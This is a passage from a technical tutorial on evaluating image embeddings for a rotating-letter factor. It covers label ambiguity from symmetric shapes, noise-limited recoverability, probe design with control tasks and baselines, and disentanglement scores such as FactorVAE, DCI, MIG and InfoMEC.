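Some angles should be held out of training in whole arcs, such as 60 to 90 degrees and 200 to 230 degrees. If the held-out angles were scattered at random, each would have a neighbour one degree away in the training set, and a predictor could succeed by matching each test image to a near-copy. Locatello and colleagues use no separate test set, reasoning that they can sample endlessly from a generator they know completely. That is sound for measuring average performance, but it cannot show whether an encoder has learned the circular structure or only memorized individual angles.

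### Symmetric shapes make the label ambiguous

The dataset uses an F because it looks different at every orientation. Among the dSprites shapes, this is true only of the heart, since a square looks the same after every quarter-turn and an ellipse after every half-turn.

The symmetry of squares and ellipses sharply lowers orientation scores. Even an embedding that tracks a square perfectly leaves four possible angles, and a predictor that picks one of them is wrong by 0, 90, 90 or 180 degrees. The average error is 90 degrees, the same as for random guessing. If a predictor outputs the cosine and sine instead, its best answer is zero for both, the average over the four possibilities. Both results also hold for an ellipse. The usual measure for such predictions is R², the share of a factor's variance that a predictor accounts for. On the full dSprites dataset, a perfect embedding would reach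 an R² of only about one third for the cosine and sine of the orientation, all of it from the hearts.

The symmetry is visible in a plot of a model's predictions against the labels. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) made this plot for a model that infers rotation without labels, and each shape's symmetry was immediately apparent. On the dSprites grid, the repeats are only approximate because the orientations run from 0 to 360 degrees in steps of 9.23 degrees. A square at 92.3 degrees is 2.3 degrees away from an upright one, which moves its corners by less than a pixel.

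Researchers have tried several repairs. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images. Every remaining image has one label, but a square near 90 degrees still looks almost the same as a square at 0, even though their labels are at opposite ends of the scale. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) merges the labels, so that a square has the same label at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The merged labels are accurate for each shape, but they make shape and orientation depend on each other, because an image labelled 200 degrees cannot be a square.

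Digits are harder because their symmetries are irregular. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) rotated each of the 60,000 MNIST training digits by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and ran a trained classifier on the rotated copies. It added a copy to the dataset as another upright digit if the classifier recognized it as a digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The added copies came from some zeros, ones and eights, and from sixes and nines, which turn into each other. After random rotation, the dataset had 82,483 images. The dataset preserves the ambiguity about each digit's angle, which is correct for a model that predicts a range of possible angles but makes any single-angle error meaningless.

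MPI3D avoids the problem through the design of its robot. All its objects have axes of symmetry, but neither joint turns an object around one of these axes, so the arm's position is always visible in the photograph. In a drawn image, an asymmetric shape makes the angle visible. One can check a shape by comparing the clean images at all 360 angles and confirming that no two distant angles give similar images.

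### When the noise gives the factor away

The recipe adds the static after rotating the F because rotating a finished noisy image would alter the static too. The software has to blend neighbouring pixels to place the rotated grid on the old one. With ordinary bilinear blending, the static keeps only about 44% of its original variance at most angles, but all of it when the image is upright. An encoder could then tell an upright image from a tilted one by its background texture, without using the F. Woehrer's networks learned to detect a similar artifact, the JPEG grid.

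Filtering images can also create a link between factors. Yung and colleagues crossed 614 objects with two backgrounds, four sizes and 18 angles, which should have given 88,416 rotation images, but they kept only those with at least 95% of the object inside the frame, and the published set has 39,540. A long object at full size may fit at some angles and not at others, so the mix of objects can vary with the angle even though the original design was balanced.

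Some datasets deliberately link a nuisance factor to the label to test whether a model relies on it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses Rotated-Colored MNIST, where the task is to sort digits into two classes by shape, and rotation and colour are nuisances. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, and the experimenter sets how often colour agrees with the label in each group of images. A classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time, so one that scores higher must be using colour.

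For the F, a simple check is to train a network to predict the angle from images in which the letter is hidden by a fixed central disc large enough to cover it in every orientation. If the network does better than guessing, the background contains information about the angle, and low sensitivity to noise is no longer the right criterion for an embedding.

### The recoverability ceiling

Noise can also hide the factor, and an encoder should not be penalized for failing to recover information that the image does not contain. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* assumes that every factor can be recovered exactly from the input. This is true of the hearts in dSprites but not of a letter F under heavy static.

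For Gaussian noise on every pixel, one can calculate the limit. Treat the clean image at angle θ as a list of 1,024 brightness values, f(θ), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The noisy image is

x = f(θ) + s·ε,

where ε is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The sensitivity of the image to the angle is

g = ‖df/dθ‖,

the square root of the summed squares of how fast each pixel changes, per radian. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, define the local scale of any factor in this way.

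A small turn of δ radians moves the clean image a distance g·δ in one particular direction in the space of 1,024 brightness values. The noise moves the image in all directions at once, but only the part that lies along that one direction looks like a turn, and this part has standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. Someone who measures the image's position along that direction therefore knows the angle to within about

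s / g radians.

By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a standard deviation below s/g. With g = 10, this limit is 0.05 radian (2.9 degrees) for s = 0.5 and 0.2 radian (11.5 degrees) for s = 2.

A sensitivity of 10 is about right for the small F. When the F turns, its edges sweep across pixels, fastest at the ends of the strokes, and adding up the squared changes along the outline gives a g of roughly 14 for a white F on black. At 70% of that contrast, g is 10. Doubling the height of the F would raise g about 2.8 times, while a disc has a g of 0, so its angle can't be recovered even without noise. Sensitivity also differs between factors, so the same noise can hide one factor but not another. Gupta and colleagues show that an object's hue affects the image in proportion to the object's size, whereas a change in size affects it only in proportion to the square root of the size.

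The formula covers only small errors. Under strong noise, an image may look more like an F at a completely different angle than one at its true angle. The F in the recipe and its upside-down version differ in 36 pixels, so at 70% contrast the two images are a distance of 4.2 apart. The upside-down F fits better whenever noise moves the image more than halfway towards it, and the last column below gives the probability of this.

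| Noise s | Best angle error (s/g) | Bits about the angle, roughly, at most | Chance that an upside-down F fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.9° | 4.9 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 1 | 5.7° | 3.9 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.5° | 2.9 | 15% |

The 11.5-degree figure for s = 2 is therefore optimistic, because one image in seven can lead to an error of 180 degrees. The third column also shows that at s = 0.5 an embedding needs only about 4.9 bits of information about the angle to be sufficient, rather than 8.5.

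Noise can also enter before the image is generated. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one view of the data contains a factor only as a noisy copy, equal to 0.7 times the true value plus independent noise. The best prediction of the factor from that copy has an R² of 0.49.

If we know how the data were generated, we can find the best achievable error directly instead of using the formula. When every pixel has Gaussian noise of equal strength and all angles are equally likely, the most probable angle is the one whose clean image is closest to the noisy image, so we only need to compare each test image with 360 templates. This method also counts the large errors that the formula leaves out.

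Photographs have no templates, so a practical substitute is to estimate the ceiling by training the same network architecture on the same images with the true labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) ran this check on the MPI3D photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Even with labels, the network could consistently infer only five of the seven factors. The object's shape and size remained somewhat ambiguous in the original images, so an unsupervised method that misses them on this dataset may not be at fault. A supervised network can also fall short of the true limit, so its score is a lower bound on what is recoverable. If an unsupervised embedding scores higher, the estimate was too low and needs a better network or more training data.

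Any result on noisy data should include the minimum achievable error. For the F, a probe that is typically 6 degrees off has recovered nearly all the available information at s = 1, but its error is twice the minimum at s = 0.5. Results on data with ambiguous labels should likewise include the best achievable score. For example, an R² of 0.3 for orientation in dSprites is close to the ceiling of about one third.

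## Testing whether the factor can be read from the embedding

To measure how close an embedding comes to the best achievable error, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that outputs the factor from the embedding alone. If the probe can correctly predict the angle of the F in new images, the embedding contains the angle.

### The probe procedure

1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights stop changing, and compute the embedding of every image.
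2. Split the images into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing its settings and a test set for the final score. Draw new static for every image, and keep whole arcs of angles for a separate test set.
3. Rescale each code dimension to mean 0 and variance 1, using the training images only. Then train a linear probe, whose outputs are weighted sums of the code dimensions plus a constant.
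4. Train a nonlinear probe, such as a network with one or two hidden layers, on the same embeddings.
5. Report both probes' errors on the test sets, with the spread over several random seeds.

For an angle, the probe predicts the cosine and sine. The two-argument arctangent, a standard function that returns the direction of a point from its coordinates, converts the outputs back into an angle. The score is then the circular error, the shorter way round from the true angle θ to the predicted angle θ̂:

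error = min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360 − |θ̂ − θ|).

Woehrer uses the same decoding step and formula. A prediction of 359 degrees for an F at 1 degree has an error of 2 degrees, not 358. The largest possible error is 180 degrees. When all angles are equally likely, a guess that ignores the image is wrong by 90 degrees on average.

The median error should accompany the mean, because a few upside-down mistakes can inflate the mean. With noise of strength s = 1 on every pixel, the small errors of an ideal predictor average about 4.5 degrees. But about 2% of images look more like an upside-down F, and errors of 180 degrees on those raise the mean to roughly 8, while the median stays near 4.

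How the data are split into training and test sets can matter as much as the choice of probe. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, probed the frozen vision encoders of several models that answer questions about images. They rotated photographs in steps of one degree, put 80% of the rotated versions of each photograph in the training set, and fitted linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of the rotation angle. The mean error was below 3 degrees for every photograph. For a photograph of a dog, the mean error with LLaVA-OneVision's encoder was 0.67 degrees.

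However, each probe dealt with a single picture, and nearly every test image was one degree away from a training image. Gopinath and colleagues also pasted a rotated patch onto a background, and found that the probe's estimates of the patch's angle became nearly random when they rotated the background significantly too. These probes had learned what one scene looks like at each angle, which is a much weaker result than a general readout of orientation.

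*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on objects that were absent from the training set. It used photographs of 73 products on a turntable and trained the probes to classify the rotation between two views from the difference between their embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored about 98 at detecting whether the object had turned, 28 to 30 at telling small, medium and large turns apart, and 15 to 20 at picking the exact angle from nine options. Gopinath and colleagues also tested the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which looks far less precise here, where the objects are new. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, because a turntable also reveals new sides of an object.

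Both studies also found that the full models did worse than the probes. LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" for 149 of the 180 rotations of the dog. A probe can therefore show that an embedding contains the angle, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

A gap between the linear and nonlinear probes indicates how the embedding stores a factor. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, predicted the hue, saturation and brightness of photographs from the embeddings of many pretrained networks. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, switching to a nonlinear probe lowered the error by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness, so the embeddings held much of the colour information in a nonlinear form. For several speech models, however, linear probes more accurately estimated how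 much pitch shift or white noise the researchers had added. Small nonlinear probes can overfit, so the lower of the two test errors is the better estimate of what an embedding contains.

### Baselines

An error of 20 degrees is much better than guessing, but it could still be a poor result. Four comparisons help to interpret it.

The null encoder replaces each embedding with random numbers unrelated to the image. Its test error should be about 90 degrees, and a clearly lower error means information is leaking between the training and test sets. Its training error can be zero, because a linear probe can generally fit any labels when the code has at least as many dimensions as there are training images. For LLaVA-OneVision, Gopinath and colleagues had about 3.4 million numbers per image and 144 training images, so only test errors could be informative.

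A linear probe on the raw pixels gives a baseline for how easy the factor was to read before any encoding. The F has more ink towards the top left, so its centre of brightness is about 1.3 pixels from the point around which it turns. As the F rotates, that centre moves around a circle, and its coordinates are weighted sums of the pixels. On clean images, a linear probe can therefore read the angle almost exactly without an encoder. With noise of strength s = 0.5 on every pixel, even the best pair of weighted sums has a typical error of 15 to 20 degrees, compared with a limit of 2.9 degrees. An encoder that reduces a linear probe's error to 5 degrees has therefore made the angle much easier to read.

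The raw-pixel probe needs a penalty on large weights to be a fair comparison. Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, used linear regression to predict the sine of the angle between two rotated, coloured digits. The error was 0.010 for their own embedding, 0.025 for SimCLR, a standard method, and 42.5 for raw pixels. A sine is never larger than 1, so always predicting zero would have given a far smaller error than the pixel regression. Koyama and colleagues observe that the pixel regression gives no reasonable outputs outside its training set. The regression overfitted, so its error is little evidence of how hard the angle is to read from pixels.

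An untrained encoder, which has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, often does surprisingly well because a random network can transform its input without destroying the information in it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to label words by part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. Accuracy was 96.6% for ELMo's second layer and 96.3% for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. Judged by accuracy alone, training that layer seems to have made almost no difference.

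The remaining comparison is with the supervised ceiling, which is estimated by matching templates or by training a network on the images with the true labels. This comparison shows how much of the error is due to noise in the images.

### When the probe computes the factor itself

A powerful probe can extract the angle from any embedding that preserves the image, including a copy of the pixels. Because such a probe can do the image recognition itself, its success shows only that the encoder preserved information about the angle.

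Even a linear probe can reach the ceiling directly from raw pixels if it has one output per degree. Matching a noisy image to the closest of the 360 clean templates is equivalent to computing 360 weighted sums of the pixels, each plus a constant, and picking the largest. The probe can do this with 369,000 weights that store the templates. The cosine-and-sine probe has only 2,050 weights and cannot reach the ceiling from raw pixels. A linear probe is not necessarily simple, so a report should also give its number of outputs and weights.

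#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's power by training it on a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Penalising large weights and using fewer training examples also raised selectivity, but dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, did not do so consistently.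 Selectivity was also higher for ELMo's second layer (31.4) than for the untrained network (20.6).

A control task for the F can shuffle the 360 angles once, so that every F at 40 degrees has, say, the label 213. If the embedding is a clean circle, a linear probe with two outputs cannot learn the shuffled labels, so its error on them stays close to 90 degrees. A large network can memorise all 360 pairs and do almost as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

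*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probes that succeed through their own capacity. But the control has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels make a trivial task unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for this task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.5% accuracy on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other experiments in the same work suggested the opposite. One problem is that a probe can memorise a label for each word only if it can identify the word from the embedding. Likewise, a probe tested on shuffled angles must identify the true angle before it can look up the false label. A low control error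 can therefore reflect a good embedding as well as a powerful probe.

A control is more useful when it targets a shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on a language model's internal states. A state's position in the chain of reasoning partly predicted the label, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. For an F of varying brightness, the equivalent of the second control would be to shuffle the angles among images of equal brightness.

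#### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. If the embeddings make the labels easy to predict, the message is short. The message is longer if the probe needs many examples or many finely tuned weights.

Their online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without compression, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then compress the next block, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

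L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | embedding),

where the sum covers all later labels and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one. Sending 10,000 angles without compression takes about 84,900 bits, or 8.5 per image. With noise of strength s = 0.5 on every pixel, an image reveals at most about 4.9 bits about the angle, so no embedding can get the total much below 36,000.

The alternative is a variational code, which sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. It uses more bits for weights that need to be precise, and removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that this gives an upper bound on the description length.

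Voita and Titov repeated the word-labelling experiment with both codes. For ELMo's bottom layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code took 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, and the variational code took 163 and 267. The variational probe kept 33 and 49 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers for the real labels, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of ten probe designs, whereas description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

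Description length depends on how many labels are sent, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. With few labels, most of the length comes from learning, which favours an embedding that is quick to learn from. With many, the final accuracy matters more, so the ranking of two embeddings can change with the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the target error instead and measuring how much learning is needed to reach it. For the F, one could count the images a probe needs to get within, say, one degree of the ceiling.

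#### The loss-capacity curve

Another option is to test probes of many sizes and plot the error against the size. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, do this to separate how much an embedding contains about a factor from how easy that information is to use. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the lowest loss that any probe reaches. Explicitness, E, comes from the area between the curve and its own lowest point:

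E = 1 − area / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

Here κ is the probe's capacity, ℓ_base is the loss from always guessing the average, and ℓ_best is the lowest possible loss. If the smallest probe already reaches the embedding's lowest loss, the area is zero and E is 1. If the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows, E is 0.

Eastwood and colleagues tested several embeddings on the MPI3D photographs and on Cars3D. The comparison included the true factors with a little noise, the true factors linearly mixed together, raw pixels and a ResNet18 network trained on the ImageNet photographs. It also included two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into ten numbers and learn to rebuild it. These are the scores with neural-network probes:

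| Embedding | MPI3D: I | MPI3D: E | Cars3D: I | Cars3D: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| β-VAE (stronger compression) | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ResNet18 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Raw pixels match the trained ResNet18 on MPI3D and beat both autoencoders. Eastwood and colleagues attribute part of this to size. A larger embedding gives the linear probe more weights, and their capacity scale for neural networks counts only weights beyond those. Explicitness also depends on the type of probe. On MPI3D, raw pixels scored 0.82 with neural networks and 0.44 with a probe built on random wave-like features. The linearly mixed factors scored 1.00 with neural networks and 0.72 with random forests, which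 combine many decision trees.

Explicitness predicted how well low-capacity probes performed on 14 further tasks. Across 30 embeddings, its correlation with linear-probe performance was 0.96. This is unsurprising because the tasks were simple functions of the factors.

E is misleading without I, because the area is measured from the embedding's own lowest loss rather than the best possible loss. A null encoder has a flat curve at ℓ_base, so its area is about zero and its explicitness is close to 1, the best score. E is also too high for every embedding if ℓ_best is set to zero when noise in the images makes zero loss unattainable, because the denominator is then too large. For the noisy F, ℓ_best should be the loss at the supervised ceiling.

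### Looking for a ring

A factor on a circle should leave a loop in the embedding, and one can look for it without training a probe. The simplest way is to project the embeddings into two dimensions, for example along the two directions in which they vary most, and colour each point by the F's angle. The colours should go around the loop once, in order. If they go around twice, each point on the loop stands for two opposite angles, so the embedding does not distinguish the F from its upside-down version.

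Persistent homology detects loops without a projection. It links every pair of points closer than a given distance, fills in any triangle whose three sides are linked, and repeats this as the distance grows. For 36 points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points link at a distance of 0.17, which closes the loop, and the loop fills in at 1.73. Chance gaps between points also produce loops, but these usually disappear soon after they form. One loop that lasts far longer than the others is evidence of a ring. It does not show which factor produced the ring, so the angles still need checking against the labels.

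*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) tested this on a noisy circle. With ordinary distances, persistent homology already performed badly in a few tens of dimensions, because noise in many dimensions comes to dominate the distances. With spectral distances, which measure how well two points connect through a network of near neighbours, it found the loop in more than ten times as many dimensions, but eventually failed too.

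Lubbers, Lookman and Barros (2018), in *Inferring low-dimensional microstructure representations using convolutional neural networks*, looked for a ring as the noise increased. Their images were synthetic textures modelled on micrographs of materials, with parallel stripes at angles from 0 to 180 degrees. They bent the stripes with random smooth distortions of adjustable strength A. They encoded the images with VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, without training it further. From its activations they computed a texture vector of several hundred thousand numbers per image, recording which features tend to occur together.

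They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange 50 images on a plane so that the distances between points matched the distances between texture vectors as closely as possible. To read off an angle, they took each point's direction from the centre of the ring and halved it, because stripes look the same after half a turn. Only the starting point of this readout has to be chosen, so it cannot compute the angle itself, as a trained probe could.

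At low noise (A = 1), the points formed a ring whose order matched the true angles well. At A = 4 the points were scattered, but the recovered angles were still accurate, and the method worked well up to about A = 4.5. Lubbers and colleagues repeated the procedure with the power spectrum, a standard summary of which wavelengths and directions an image contains. The power spectrum recovered the angles well only between about A = 2 and A = 3.5.

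The mismatch between distances on the plane and the original distances, called stress, rose steadily with the noise for both methods. Lubbers and colleagues explain that without noise the images vary along a single curve, and that noise spreads them into a space of many dimensions that cannot fit on a plane. The angle remained readable even after the plane no longer represented the embedding well, so high stress is not evidence that a factor is missing.

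The ring probably survived because the distortions were smooth, unlike pixel static, and because the texture vector sums activations over the whole image, which averages out much of the randomness. Neither reason would apply to an embedding that copied static into hundreds of dimensions.

Two dimensions can also be too few to show every factor. Lubbers and colleagues made 1,000 textures that varied in angle, stripe width and noise strength, and tried to predict stripe width and noise strength from the embedding with linear regression. With a two-dimensional embedding, the R² was 0.53 for stripe width and 0.18 for noise strength. With four dimensions, both were about 0.90.

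### What each pattern of results means

| Result for the F | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Cosine-and-sine probe close to the ceiling, with control error near 90° | The angle is present and easy to read |
| Linear probe poor, nonlinear probe close to the ceiling | The angle is present but in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear probe is computing it; check selectivity or description length |
| Both probes poor, supervised network good | The encoder has lost the angle, or the probes are too small or have too little data |
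| Both probes and the supervised network poor | The noise hides the angle, or the labels are ambiguous |
| Raw pixels or an untrained encoder do equally well | Training did not make the angle easier to read |
| Low training error, test error near 90° | The probe memorised its training images |
| Null encoder clearly below 90° on test images | Information is leaking between training and test sets |
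| Good on the training angles, poor on held-out arcs | The encoder or probe learned separate angles, not a circle |
| Errors cluster near 0° and 180° | The embedding, or the noise in the images, confuses the F with its upside-down version |
| High explicitness (E), low informativeness (I) | There is little to read, and small probes already read all of it |
| Good linear probe, no visible ring | Other variation, often noise, is larger than the circle |
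| Clear ring, but its order does not match the angle | The ring comes from another factor |

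## Scoring whether factors are kept apart

A probe uses the whole embedding at once, so it cannot show whether two factors share a dimension, as angle a and brightness b do in the embedding (a + b, a − b). Testing modularity and compactness requires scores that compare single dimensions with single factors.

Carbonneau and colleagues sort these scores into three families. Intervention-based scores come from comparing images that share the value of a factor. Predictor-based scores come from training a probe and examining which dimensions it relies on. Information-based scores come from estimating the mutual information between each dimension and each factor. Most scores in all three families range from 0 to 1.

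### Fixing a factor: the FactorVAE score

If every image in a batch has the same angle, the dimension that encodes the angle should hardly change within the batch. The FactorVAE score relies on this. Locatello and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Embed 10,000 random images and record the variance of each code dimension. Drop dimensions whose variance is below 0.05.
2. Pick a factor at random, fix it at a random value, and draw 64 images in which everything else varies.
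3. Divide each dimension's variance within the batch by its variance from step 1. The dimension with the smallest ratio wins the batch.
4. Repeat this for 10,000 batches, and assign each dimension to the factor for which it wins most often.
5. On 5,000 new batches, count how often the winning dimension's factor is the one held fixed.

The score is the share of correct answers in step 5. With K factors, a random embedding gets about 1/K.

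The procedure uses only the dimension that varies least. A factor can occupy five dimensions, or one of the other dimensions can mix three factors, without changing the result.

The older BetaVAE score is similar, but it trains a linear classifier to predict which factor was fixed from the average differences between images that share that factor. The classifier can combine several dimensions, which makes the score more lenient. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) applies both scores to constructed encoders, including one that rotates the factors into each other without losing information. That encoder has a BetaVAE score of 0.96 and a FactorVAE score of 0.34, about the same as a random encoder's FactorVAE score of 0.33.

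### Examining a predictor: DCI

Eastwood and Williams compute DCI by training one predictor per factor and recording how much each predictor relies on each dimension. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, their names for modularity, compactness and explicitness. The predictor can be a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero, and a dimension's importance is then the size of its weight. It can also be a random forest, where importance is the share of the trees' decisions that use the dimension.

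Let R_ij be the importance of dimension i for factor j, with K factors and D dimensions. Dividing a dimension's importances by their sum gives shares P_ij, and the modularity of that dimension is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

The sum equals the negative of the entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base K so that the largest possible entropy is 1. A dimension that matters to only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that matters equally to all factors scores 0. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so unused dimensions hardly count.

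Compactness works the other way round. Dividing a factor's importances by their sum gives shares Q_ij, and

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_D Q_ij.

Informativeness is the error of the predictors themselves.

DCI treats a predictor's importances as showing where the information is, but the importances also depend on the type of predictor. In Eastwood and Williams' experiment with rendered teapots, InfoGAN had a modularity of 0.75 and a β-VAE had 0.66 with lasso predictors. With random forests, the two were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.90.

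### Comparing the best two dimensions: SAP and MIG

Two other scores assume that each factor belongs in exactly one dimension, and measure how far the best dimension is ahead of the second best. The separated attribute predictability score, or SAP, fits a straight line from each dimension to each factor and compares the R² values:

SAP = average over factors of (R² of best dimension − R² of second best).

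The mutual information gap, or MIG, uses mutual information instead, which also detects curved relationships, and divides by the factor's entropy:

MIG = average over factors of [I(best; factor) − I(second best; factor)] / H(factor).

Both scores measure compactness. The same dimension can be the best one for two factors, so neither score guarantees modularity. Neither depends on any dimension after the second-best.

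Estimating mutual information for continuous dimensions usually means sorting their values into bins. Locatello and colleagues use 20 bins and 10,000 images. The number and placement of the bins affect the estimate, so the same embedding can get different MIG scores.

### A worked example

Suppose the F points in one of 16 directions, which is 4 bits, and has one of 8 brightness levels, which is 3 bits. An encoder produces three code dimensions:

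- Dimension 1 records which 45-degree sector the F points into.
- Dimension 2 has four values. They combine which half of that sector the F points into with whether its brightness is in the upper or lower half of the range.
- Dimension 3 records the brightness level within that half.

Together the dimensions hold all 7 bits. This is the mutual information between each dimension and each factor, in bits:

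| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (4 bits) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Brightness (3 bits) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For MIG, the angle's gap is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.50 and the brightness's gap is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The average is 0.42.

For DCI, we can use the same numbers as importances, although in practice a predictor would supply them. Dimensions 1 and 3 each matter for only one factor, so their modularity is 1. Dimension 2 matters equally for both, so its modularity is 0. The three dimensions have 3, 2 and 2 of the 7 units of importance, so the overall modularity is 3/7 + 0 + 2/7 = 0.71.

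For compactness, the angle's shares are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Their entropy to base 3 is 0.51, so the angle's compactness is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. The brightness's shares are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so its compactness is 0.42. The average compactness is 0.45.

The FactorVAE score of this embedding is 1, the maximum. Dimension 1 does not change when the angle is fixed, and dimension 3 does not change when the brightness is fixed. Dimension 2 never has the lowest normalized variance in a batch, so its mixing does not affect the score.

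### Matching by correlation: MCC

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different dimension, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation:

MCC = (1/K) × max over one-to-one pairings of Σ |correlation(factor, its dimension)|.

The correlation score usually uses Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. Another version uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, so a monotonic distortion doesn't lower the score. Both versions assume that each factor needs only one dimension and that the factors are independent.

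MCC is the most common score in some fields. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. MCC appeared in 25 of them, the R² of a probe in 9 and DCI in 2.

### Using the whole table: InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, propose three separate scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness, which they call InfoM, InfoE and InfoC. Like MIG, InfoM and InfoC start from mutual information divided by the factor's entropy. But they replace the gap with a ratio, the largest entry divided by the sum of all entries, because a gap does not depend on the smaller entries. For modularity,

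InfoM = (average over dimensions of [largest entry / sum of entries] − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The 1/K terms rescale the result so that a dimension equally informative about every factor contributes 0. InfoC does the same for each factor across the D dimensions. In the worked example, InfoM is 0.71 and InfoC is 0.56.

For continuous dimensions, Hsu and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points rather than from bins. In their tests, bin estimates changed greatly with the binning strategy, while neighbour estimates changed little with the number of neighbours. They also remove inactive dimensions, whose values hardly vary, before averaging. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) explains that InfoE measures how much of the uncertainty about a factor a predictor of a chosen type can remove.

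An embedding with more active dimensions than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. If each dimension encodes only one factor, at least one factor must be encoded by two or more dimensions. Hsu and colleagues' model shows this trade-off on 3D Shapes, with an InfoM of 0.99 and an InfoC of 0.53. A competing autoencoder had a higher InfoC, 0.62.

### The sine-and-cosine test

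An angle needs two coordinates, so an embedding that stores it properly cannot be compact. Carbonneau and colleagues measured how this affects the scores, using codes they constructed directly instead of training an encoder. The first code stored the cosine and sine of four independent angles, which took eight dimensions. The second stored each factor as two identical copies, and the third stored two factors as four identical copies each. All three codes preserve all the information about their factors.

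| Score | Cosine and sine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI modularity, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI informativeness, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI informativeness, lasso | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

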